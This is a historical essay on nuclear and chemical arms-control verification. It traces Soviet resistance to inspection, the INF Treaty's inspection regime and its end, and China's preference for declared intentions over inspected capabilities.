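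Relying on satellites restricted what the treaties could limit. Satellites could photograph a silo, but they couldn't show how many warheads were on the missile inside or how many spare missiles were in a warehouse. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and each side could put more warheads on its missiles without breaking the treaty. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, partly closed this gap by forbidding either side to put more warheads on a missile than that type had carried in tests. This limited the Soviet SS-18 to ten warheads, although it could have carried many more.

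Shearer argues that limiting launchers encouraged both sides to build missiles with many warheads, which made each missile a more tempting target. Soviet resistance to inspection explains only part of this buildup, because the United States began deploying such missiles in 1970, two years before SALT I.

### Where Soviet leaders allowed access

Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that some of the inspections Soviet negotiators accepted in the 1960s and 1970s were unlikely to take place, such as visits to other countries' stations on the Moon under the Outer Space Treaty. Others did not directly affect the nuclear powers, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's checks on states without nuclear weapons.

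The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had more practical effect. Its twelve original members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, banned military activity on the continent and gave one another's observers access to every station at any time. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964. Antarctica had no Soviet arms factories, missile bases or towns, so the visitors could learn little beyond whether the Soviet Union was complying.

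The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions applied to Soviet territory itself. Soviet engineers were using nuclear explosions for civilian work, and a government could have disguised a weapons test as one of these. The treaty required each side to admit the other's observers to group explosions with a combined force of more than 150 kilotons. Kokeyev and Androsov see this as a forerunner of on-site inspection and as evidence that the two governments could have agreed on more in the 1970s. But the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, so neither side used its right to send observers during this period. In February 1985, a month before Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet government also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear plants.

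### Why they refused the rest

Fear of targeting and fear of contact with foreigners could each explain a closed border, but the two plans of 1955 help to distinguish between them. Khrushchev refused Open Skies, which would have mapped bases and factories without placing foreigners among Soviet citizens. He pressed for the control posts, which would have mapped very little but put foreigners at ports and railway junctions, where they would have met ordinary people. His government therefore seems to have feared targeting more than contact with foreigners in 1955. This inference depends on the offer of control posts being sincere, and Soviet leaders may have expected the West to reject it.

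Khrushchev gave another reason in his memoirs, part of which appeared in the West in 1974. He recalled that inspectors would have discovered that the country was relatively weak, which might have encouraged an attack. The admission is believable because it does him no credit. In the late 1950s he had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But in September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 long-range missiles ready to launch. A force that small would also have been vulnerable if its location were known, so the fear of exposing weakness and the fear of exposing targets reinforced each other.

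Both fears should have faded by the early 1970s. Satellites had found the missile bases, and the Soviet arsenal was now roughly equal to the American one. Yet the refusals continued for more than a decade. Kokeyev and Androsov think the caution was understandable before parity but outdated afterwards, and they blame its survival largely on habit. They write that Western insistence on inspection had created a distrust that became "a stable bias".

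Secrecy within the Soviet state probably contributed to the continued refusal of inspection. John Newhouse recounts in his 1973 history of SALT that General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation. The Americans already had the information, so Ogarkov was keeping it only from his own colleagues. Foreign inspectors would have threatened military officers' control over what other Soviet officials knew, even where the inspections told Washington nothing new.

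The Soviet Union's communist government had not always opposed inspection. In 1928 it proposed disarmament treaties that provided for on-site inspection of suspected violations and permanent monitoring of arms production. The United States, in instructions from 1926, had ruled out any inspection by foreigners. The Soviet Union was weak and the great powers were unlikely to accept its offer, but the offer shows that Soviet leaders could advocate intrusive inspection when they thought it served them.

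Some of the later secrecy concealed a violation. After signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which did not provide for inspectors, the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Inspectors with access to its laboratories might have discovered this. But the programme can't explain why Moscow had refused inspection of other weapons in the two decades before the ban.

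Soviet negotiators also used inspection as a bargaining chip. A country that is behind in an arms race wants its rival to disarm before inspectors arrive, while the country that is ahead wants inspection first. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed that all states disarm completely within four years, after which inspectors could go anywhere. Two years later the American and Soviet negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed on a statement of principles that promised inspectors unrestricted access without a veto. But McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and Zorin refused, calling this control over armaments rather than over disarmament. Counting the remaining weapons would have exposed Soviet strength while it still mattered, but without that count nobody could have known whether a country had destroyed half its missiles or a tenth of them.

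Moscow also had little to gain from reciprocal access because the United States was an open society. Shearer points out that Soviet analysts could already follow American weapons programmes in congressional hearings and magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

Soviet officials long complained that Western governments demanded inspection so that Moscow would refuse. Kokeyev and Androsov repeat the complaint, and the events of 1955 lend it some support. In May the Soviet Union accepted several terms that the West had been urging. In July John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that his delegation had quietly kept a ban on the bomb off the agenda for further talks. In September, as Clemens and Griffiths recount, the American delegate Harold Stassen placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position his government had taken before the summit. Eisenhower later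 said he had known that the Soviet leaders would reject Open Skies. In 1970 the United States offered to ban missiles with multiple warheads, but only with on-site inspection, and some American officials thought that colleagues had added the condition to make sure Moscow refused.

The minutes of that July meeting also contain evidence against the complaint. Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat Open Skies as a propaganda stunt, Stassen's staff were already working out the details, and Eisenhower was willing to accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals. American negotiators later cut their demand for test-ban inspections from twenty to seven, and they signed the treaties of 1963 and 1972, which provided for no inspections. A government that only wanted a refusal would have had little reason to make these concessions. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that Western governments sometimes insisted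 on verification because they wanted agreements that would work.

Some American officials doubted that inspection would be enough even if Moscow accepted it. In August 1985 one of them sent Shearer's monograph to the director of the CIA and asked in a covering note why the United States would want an inspection-based treaty with a country so "neurotic about secrecy and deception".

Soviet leaders could have tested whether American offers were sincere by accepting one. In Eisenhower's account of the Geneva summit, Khrushchev remarked the day after their talk at the buffet that some people made proposals only for propaganda, knowing others would reject them. Eisenhower answered, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the president.

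## How the Soviet Union came to accept inspection under the INF Treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which opened Soviet missile bases and the missile factory at Votkinsk to American inspectors. Historians can follow this reversal closely because participants kept notes and archives have published records from the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, so accounts of the military's part rely mostly on memoirs and interviews.

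### From test sites to missile bases

In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. In December he wrote to President Reagan that he would allow inspection of Soviet test sites if the Americans joined the moratorium. *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that under this plan instruments in six other countries would do most of the monitoring, and American inspectors could visit if the readings left any doubt. Reagan's spokesman welcomed the inspections but rejected the moratorium. He added that Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to the Nevada test site without conditions, but none had come.

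Like Soviet proposals since 1946, the offer called for the ban to take effect before inspections began. American officials suspected that Moscow could easily pause testing because it had just finished a round of tests. Even so, Time reported that the hint of on-site inspection persuaded Reagan, who had flatly refused to discuss a test ban, to suggest that experts from the two countries meet to discuss verification. His response may have encouraged Gorbachev to think that offering inspection could win concessions.

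In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all states give up nuclear weapons by the end of the century. His letter to Reagan, which the National Security Archive has published, offered on-site inspection of the destruction and any further verification measures the two sides could agree on. The General Staff drew up the plan under its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, while Gorbachev hoped they would accept. The drafters committed themselves to very little by offering inspection in a plan they expected to be rejected. In April, Gorbachev asked visiting American congressmen why the United States did not test his intentions by accepting. Eisenhower had challenged Khrushchev in much the same way in 1955.

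The first agreement that admitted inspectors dealt with military exercises. Since January 1984, thirty-five states had been negotiating in Stockholm over ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely, such as giving advance notice of large manoeuvres. NATO wanted on-site inspection and the Soviet delegation opposed it. On 26 June 1986 Gorbachev invited his negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to a Politburo meeting, a breach of protocol. Kosaka recounts in *Overcoming the Second Cold War* that Akhromeyev argued against inspection at the meeting and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. Two months later Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection.

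The agreement followed in September. From January 1987, each participating state could inspect military activities on another's territory without the host's consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* noted that Moscow had never before allowed such inspections of forces deep inside the country. Soviet generals disliked the provision, and Lundin, writing about the same talks, recalls strong resistance from the military in several countries.

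West European governments had been ready to accept an agreement without on-site inspection. In June, West German officials drafted a compromise that replaced it with better arrangements for invited observers. The package that Britain and West Germany gave the Soviet ambassador in July did not provide for inspection either, although the Americans still considered it essential. Gorbachev could have tried to exploit this difference among the allies, but his government accepted inspection.

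Agreement on missiles was harder to reach. In 1977 the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach any part of Western Europe. In late 1983 NATO responded by deploying American cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a fast and accurate ballistic missile based in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he agreed to remove such missiles from Europe, but only as part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield partly in space. Reagan would not accept those restrictions.

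On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, advised him in a memorandum to negotiate on the European missiles separately. The Politburo agreed the next day. In late March the Soviet government called for inspection anywhere and at any time. Savranskaya and Blanton describe this in one passage as a Soviet initiative that went well beyond the American position, and in another as Soviet acceptance of a proposal already under discussion, which surprised the Americans. On either account, the Soviet Union was no longer asking for less inspection than the United States. When George Shultz, the US secretary of state, visited in April, Gorbachev offered him more thorough verification than the American government was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The final treaty's inspection terms were narrower, partly because the United States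 retreated from its own broadest proposals.

### The inspection system

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. It came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy their stocks.

Verification started with an exchange of data. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment, and provided the location, a diagram and photographs of each site. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 133 Soviet sites in three countries and 34 American sites in six. The governments updated the lists every six months and reported each missile movement within 48 hours of completing it. The treaty allowed missiles only at the listed sites or in transit, so a missile anywhere else was a violation in itself.

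Baseline inspections in July and August 1988 checked these lists. Lajoie, who headed the American inspection agency, writes in *The INF Treaty* that its teams averaged two inspections a day. Soviet officers first told them that the SS-20 was too unstable to leave its canister. The officers later took one out, separated its two stages, and let the inspectors measure and weigh them with American instruments.

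During elimination inspections, teams of up to twenty inspectors watched the host country burn, crush, explode, saw up or launch its missiles. The treaty allowed each side to destroy up to a hundred missiles by launching them in the first six months. By the end of May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Of the Soviet missiles, 957 were shorter-range types, of which the United States had only 169.

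Once a base's missiles were gone, inspectors carried out a close-out inspection to confirm that it could no longer support them. They could return later because short-notice inspections covered former bases as well as working ones. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over thirteen years.

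A short-notice inspection began with at least 16 hours' warning that a team would land in the country. The team named the site it would inspect between 4 and 24 hours after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missile or launcher from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there. Before the team arrived, they could cover equipment or put away papers. Inspectors could stay for 24 hours, or 32 if the hosts agreed.

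The two governments used these rights heavily from the start. Their inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections in the summer and autumn of 1988, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two had similar first stages, so an SS-20 could have left the factory in an SS-25 canister. To address this risk, the treaty provided for portal monitoring, in which Americans at the gate measured every vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

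The Soviet Union had the right to station thirty inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Their equipment was simpler than what the Americans used at Votkinsk. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Soviets had four television cameras at Magna, compared with 28 American ones at Votkinsk, and measured vehicles with a striped pole instead of an infrared scanner.

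The Soviet Union might also have hidden SS-20s at its SS-25 bases, which housed long-range missiles and were closed to inspectors. The treaty therefore let the United States check these bases by satellite. Up to six times a year, Washington could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base. The crews had six hours to comply, and then had to leave the missiles in plain view for up to six more.

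### How the rules protected other secrets

Inspectors could visit only listed sites and look only for listed equipment. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) assured the Senate that the rules would protect American and allied forces outside the treaty, as well as sensitive intelligence and defence facilities. At the Magna plant, which still made other rocket motors, the Americans put a double fence around the part that had worked on the Pershing missile.

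Much of the protection came from a rule that inspectors could look into a building, vehicle or covered space only if it was big enough to hold something the treaty banned. If they wanted a photograph, the hosts took it with the inspectors' camera and each side kept a print. Where a canister held a missile that the treaty did not cover, inspectors could look at the outside, measure it and use a radiation detector. The readings could help distinguish the three warheads of an SS-20 from the single warhead of an SS-25 while the canister stayed shut. Inspectors recorded what they found and left any verdict to their governments.

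The most serious dispute under these rules concerned CargoScan, an American X-ray machine for rail cars leaving Votkinsk. The SS-25's second stage was within six inches of the size of the SS-20's, and the machine could measure the stage through the wall of the car. In December 1989 the two governments agreed on detailed procedures for using the machine. American technicians finished installing it in January, but in late February Soviet officials objected to the arrangements for storing magnetic tapes, operating the system jointly and protecting people from radiation. The tapes were probably a large part of the problem, because they would have held images of the inside of a modern missile that the treaty did not limit.

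On 1 March 1990 a car carrying a missile came out of the factory. The Americans asked to scan it, the Soviet side replied that the scanner was not yet approved, and the car went into a building where the inspectors could watch it. On 9 March the factory moved it out unscanned and sent two more after it. The official history records that Soviet officials opened the first missile's canister when the American commander cited his right to look inside. They let inspectors measure the other two cars by hand.

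James Baker, by then the US secretary of state, protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the site and agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections while keeping the machine effective. It was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

The outcome suggests that the Soviet officials were worried about revealing details of the SS-25 and were not smuggling out SS-20s. They accepted the check once it revealed less about the SS-25, even though it could still expose an SS-20. The Americans never got scans of the three missiles that left on 9 March, but the Soviet Union had little reason to break the treaty at the one factory with Americans living outside it.

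### Why Moscow changed its mind

Soviet leaders may have come to accept inspection because they thought it would do less harm than before, or because they wanted the treaty more. Most explanations of the reversal emphasise one or the other.

The Pershing II made the treaty valuable to Moscow. From West Germany the missile could reach important Soviet targets within minutes, and Gorbachev compared it to "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought it lacked the range to destroy the leadership in Moscow, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. Savranskaya and Blanton report that the military supported the treaty because it removed these missiles, although many officers objected to other parts of it. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the planned deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow refused. By 1987 the Pershings were in place.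 However, the earlier Stockholm agreement had already admitted inspectors without removing any Pershings.

There is good evidence that Gorbachev worried about the cost of the arms race. A few days before Reykjavik, he warned the Politburo that a new round would be "beyond our strength" and that the country was already at the limit of what it could do. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes these remarks from the notes of Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. They are stronger evidence than a memoir because Gorbachev was speaking privately to colleagues before he knew how the talks would end. His worry explains why he wanted arms control in general, and a treaty on long-range weapons most of all. But the INF Treaty itself saved little, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles and then had to pay to destroy them.

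Economic weakness did not force the Soviet Union to accept inspection either. Gorbachev's predecessors had also faced a slowing economy and a hostile American president, and they prepared for a long confrontation. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect.

Soviet military thinking had changed before Gorbachev took power. The official plan for a war in Europe called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day. Studies for the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that armies could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that radiation would kill most of the soldiers. Planners who believed this could give up nuclear missiles more easily, especially as the Soviet Union would keep its large conventional forces. But their new views on nuclear war did not make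 them willing to accept inspectors. Akhromeyev, who had overseen the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, argued against inspection at the Politburo meeting in June 1986.

Gorbachev overrode the military again in April 1987, when he agreed to scrap the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet Union had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Shevardnadze later wrote that Marshal Akhromeyev had been sitting beside Gorbachev when they discussed it, but transcripts show that Akhromeyev joined the meeting only after the discussion of these missiles had finished. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

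*Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky with the Soviet decision to accept inspection. Together they overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta finds that the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 was not decisive, even though secrecy had made its effects worse and Gorbachev was promoting glasnost, his policy of greater openness at home.

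The handling of the Oka missile is further evidence that glasnost was not the cause. In October 1987 a group of senior officials under Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the arms industry, considered a paper on the missile's range. The paper put the true range of a modified version at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans. Officials proposed hiding the range even though the government was about to let inspectors watch the missile's destruction.

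Reciprocity probably made the treaty easier to defend in Moscow, because Soviet inspectors gained access to American bases in five West European countries as well as in the United States. But it doesn't explain the change well, since Moscow had rejected Open Skies, which was also reciprocal. The Soviet Union also used its inspection rights less. At one point in the first year, 87 Americans were inspecting in the Soviet Union while 41 Soviet inspectors were at American sites. Some of this gap arose because the Soviet Union had many more missiles and bases to open.

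The remaining explanation is what Gorbachev called new thinking, the view that a country could protect itself better by political means than by preparing for a very unlikely war. In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A government that believes this has much less reason to fear foreign inspectors, because what they learn about its targets and weaknesses is useful mainly to an attacker. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, emphasises the new leaders' fear of nuclear disaster. Shevardnadze told Zubok years later that the leaders had thought disarmament essential, though he may have been protecting his reputation.

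New thinking fits the cases in which Moscow offered more than Washington wanted. In December 1987, during talks on long-range weapons, Akhromeyev proposed letting inspectors count the bombs on each bomber. Paul Nitze, the American negotiator, answered, "We cannot agree to that." Soviet negotiators may have made some of these offers expecting a refusal, as American officials had once done, but that can't explain why the Soviet Union actually admitted inspectors.

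The Stockholm decision is the most useful evidence for choosing between the explanations. It let inspectors in before there was any agreement on the Pershing II, saved almost no money, and went against the advice of the chief of the General Staff. The remaining explanation is that the political leaders' fears had changed, although Gorbachev also wanted an early success that would lead to larger agreements. Some scholars would add the domestic political upheaval that a new leader brings.

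The Politburo records only partly support this conclusion. The published summaries from 1987 are mostly about timing and American politics. Yakovlev, for example, argued in a memorandum that Reagan was weak and would soon leave office, so Gorbachev had to sign a smaller treaty quickly if he wanted a larger one. Accepting inspection removed an American objection at little risk to leaders who no longer expected an attack. Most plausibly, new thinking made inspection tolerable, while the Pershings and the cost of the arms race made the treaty worth having. Improvements in satellites cannot explain the timing, because satellites had already found the missile bases by the early 1970s.

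### What stayed closed

While American inspectors were measuring missiles, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The programme had grown in secret since such weapons were banned in 1972, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued to do so under Gorbachev.

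Western governments learned how large the programme was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors complained to Moscow in May 1990. The next day Zaikov, whose group had discussed the Oka's range, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme, according to *The Dead Hand* (2009), in which the American journalist David Hoffman used Soviet documents. Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev had known before then, but he did not disclose the programme afterwards.

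In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied having worked on weapons, and the visitors left unconvinced. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. The military never opened its own biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

The missile and biological weapons programmes exposed the Soviet government to different risks. The missiles were legal until the INF Treaty banned them, so showing them to Americans revealed no breach. Inspectors in the biological laboratories would have uncovered nearly two decades of violations. The biological weapons ban also had no inspectors, so Moscow could refuse access without breaking a promise. Missiles are large, and inspectors can count them as they leave a gate, whereas equipment for growing anthrax can also make vaccines. The INF Treaty was therefore poor evidence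 of what the same government would accept for a weapon it was hiding.

### How long the access lasted

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, when the thirteen-year inspection period ended. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. Outside experts suggested that each side let the other inspect the disputed equipment. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officials in Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display on the ground could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

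Continued inspections might not have prevented this, because the short-notice visits had covered only sites listed in the 1980s and Russia could have kept a new missile elsewhere. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from several such disputes that the outcome often depends less on technical matters than on whether the parties still think arms control protects them. The two governments had settled the argument over CargoScan within weeks because both wanted the treaty to work.

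New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year but no permanent presence at factories. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, saying Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though his government said it would stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. Putin complained that Western countries were helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. The complaint resembled Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies, but Putin made it during a war in which Ukrainian drones had already struck one of the bases. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after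 the last inspection.

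## China's preference for declared intentions over inspected capabilities

China never joined the treaties that opened Soviet and American missile bases to inspectors, and it has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear missiles it may have. Its government prefers to tell other countries what the weapons are for. In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. The office argues that each nuclear power should disclose information voluntarily and in line with its own conditions, and that at present "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance".

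Transparency of intentions is openness about policy and purpose, such as when a government would use its weapons and against whom. It differs from openness about how many weapons the government has, where they are and what they can do. China's main declaration of intent is its promise, dating from its first nuclear test in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. It also promises never to use them, or threaten to, against countries that have none.

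China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated this position in April 2026 in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, its report to the treaty's review conference. The ministry calls no-first-use "the most practical measure of transparency" and warns that inappropriate disclosure can make nuclear war more likely by upsetting strategic stability. It agrees that verification makes disarmament treaties more credible, but opposes designing verification measures separately from a particular treaty. This position allows China to support verification in general while refusing almost any specific request.

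According to Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, American officials ask for numbers because intentions can change much faster than arsenals. Chinese officials want to know whether Washington regards China as a partner or an enemy, which they can't learn from a count of warheads.

The Soviet record supports the American view. Moscow promised no first use in 1982 without changing its war plans to match, and Russia withdrew the promise in 1993. China has kept its own promise for six decades, and for much of that time it probably stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. But the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies believe China is assembling what it needs to launch missiles as soon as it detects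 an incoming attack. Such a launch would not break the promise, provided the warning was correct. But missiles that can fire within minutes are also ready for a first strike, so other countries would have to rely more on China's word.

### Why a small force stays hidden

In *A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, Zhang explains the military case for secrecy. At the time, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. They stood in silos and might take three hours to fuel, so an enemy that knew where they all were could hope to destroy them on the ground. Keeping the number of missiles secret, which Zhang calls "quantitative ambiguity", meant that an enemy could never be sure of having hit them all.

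Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each missile it has located. If it knows of 20 missiles and is certain there are no others, it has an 82 per cent chance of destroying the whole force. If it thinks there is an even chance of others it has not found, the chance of destroying the whole force falls to 41 per cent. A truthful declaration that China had only 20 missiles would raise the chance back to 82 per cent without revealing any of their locations.

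Such a declaration is much less dangerous for a country with a larger force. If it had 300 missiles and the same attacker knew where all of them were, the attacker would have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying every one. But on average only three would survive, and missile defences might stop that many. Rust (2025) reports in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that Chinese analysts have long cited American missile defence as a main reason for building more missiles.

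A no-first-use policy makes secrecy more important, because a country that intends only to retaliate needs weapons that can survive a first strike. But the secrecy that protects a retaliatory force would also hide preparations for a more aggressive one.

Zhang expected the problem to ease once China had missiles on trucks and submarines. Their survival would depend on hiding where they were, so the government could worry less about revealing how many it had.

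### What inspectors have been allowed to see

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and signed an inspection agreement with it in 1988. It has since offered 30 nuclear facilities for inspection, including power reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. The agency chooses which ones to visit, so it does not regularly inspect all 30. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept these inspections.

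In March 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information than ordinary inspections do. In countries without nuclear weapons, the protocol helps inspectors look for secret weapons work. China's version is narrower and deals mainly with its nuclear dealings with those countries. It does not limit China's nuclear weapons or show how many there are.

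Chemical inspections have gone further. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban. China's State Council Information Office says that 508 of these were at civilian industrial sites and that the total is higher than any other country's. The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, which China (2025) described to the OPCW as the world's largest. Even so, China would not have let foreign inspectors into its factories hundreds of times if it objected to them on principle.

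The Chemical Weapons Convention is easier for China to accept than nuclear inspection would be. It bans chemical weapons for every party, so inspections do not reveal which country has the smaller arsenal. The inspectors work for an international body and mostly visit sites that the host has declared. A party may also demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, but none ever has, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

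China even asks for more verification where another country is at fault. Japanese forces left about 700,000 chemical weapons on Chinese territory during the Second World War, by NTI's count, and the white paper calls on the OPCW to check their destruction more strictly. It also supports a binding verification system for the ban on biological weapons, though this commits China to little while no such system is close to agreement.

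Military plants are harder to open, but Zhang thought China could accept some inspections even there. He was considering a treaty, which China officially supports, to end production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. At a closed enrichment plant in Lanzhou, inspectors could seal the electrical switches and confirm that the cooling towers were idle without learning much else. The plutonium complex at Jiuquan would be harder to inspect, because workers there also made weapon parts, and samples from the site might reveal what the parts contained. Zhang recommended managed access. He also expected China to resist declaring how much material it had already produced, since that would reveal the maximum number of warheads it could build.

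Some of China's openness reveals very little. In March 2026 the government took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing. Construction had stopped when the plant was 85 per cent complete, so it was evidence of past restraint and contained no current secrets.

### Bargaining over the nuclear test ban

The negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ended in 1996, were the first major disarmament talks in which China took part from start to finish. China did not oppose on-site inspections, but it argued about what evidence could justify one and how many countries had to approve it.

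Every party to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would see the data from its global sensor network. The United States also wanted to use its own satellites and other national technical means to justify demands for inspections. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that China and Pakistan objected because only a few countries had such systems and because accepting them in the treaty might legitimise spying. China proposed giving the treaty organisation its own satellites, but most delegations thought them too expensive. Chinese officials have since voiced similar suspicions about American computer chips that can be monitored from abroad.

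China eventually gave way, and the final treaty lets a country base an inspection request on data from the sensor network, its own technical means, or both, provided it obtained the information in line with international law. According to CAPSS (2026), the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, still complained after the treaty's adoption that it gave national data the same status as the network's.

China was more stubborn about voting. The United States had first wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them. China wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the council, or 34 members. The chairman proposed a simple majority, or 26 members. Sha made clear that China could not sign on those terms, and in August 1996 the United States accepted 30, halfway between 26 and 34.

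Four votes might decide whether an inspection took place, because countries on the council would have political reasons to support or oppose one. But the dispute was about preventing abuse, and India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel shared China's fear that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on their bases. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998) names abuse of inspections as one of only two issues on which China held firm late in the talks. The other was its demand that every country able to test join before the treaty took effect.

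The ban was a real sacrifice for China, which had carried out 46 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States, and gave up some it had planned for new warheads. If the Chinese government had seen arms control only as a way to restrain others, it would probably have dragged out the talks until it had finished testing. Gallagher attributes China's decision to a short-lived hope that the United States was starting to accept Chinese ideas about security.

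The treaty has not come into force, and until it does, nobody can demand an inspection. China has promised to ratify it as soon as the United States does. When President Trump accused China of secret tests in November 2025, a Chinese spokesperson responded by urging the United States to keep to its own moratorium.

China has been slow to bring its part of the sensor network into operation. It agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and by April 2026 the treaty organisation, the CTBTO, had certified six of the stations. One of them, in Kunming, was already in place when the head of the CTBTO visited in 2013, but the organisation did not certify it until August 2025. The host country owns and operates the stations, so they require much less of China than inspections would.

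### Talks with Washington

During his first term, Trump wanted China to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. The Chinese government refused, and in its April 2026 report it still says three-way talks at this stage are not "fair, reasonable, or realistic". It wants the two largest nuclear powers to make deep and verifiable cuts first, after which all nuclear powers would negotiate together.

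The difference in deployed warheads gives this argument some force. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 each. *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025) puts the Chinese figure at 24, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage. An equal ceiling would permit an enormous Chinese build-up, and a lower one for China would make its inferiority permanent. The Arms Control Association takes the harsher view that Beijing has used its demand for others to go first to avoid serious discussion, which may be true even if the objection is reasonable.

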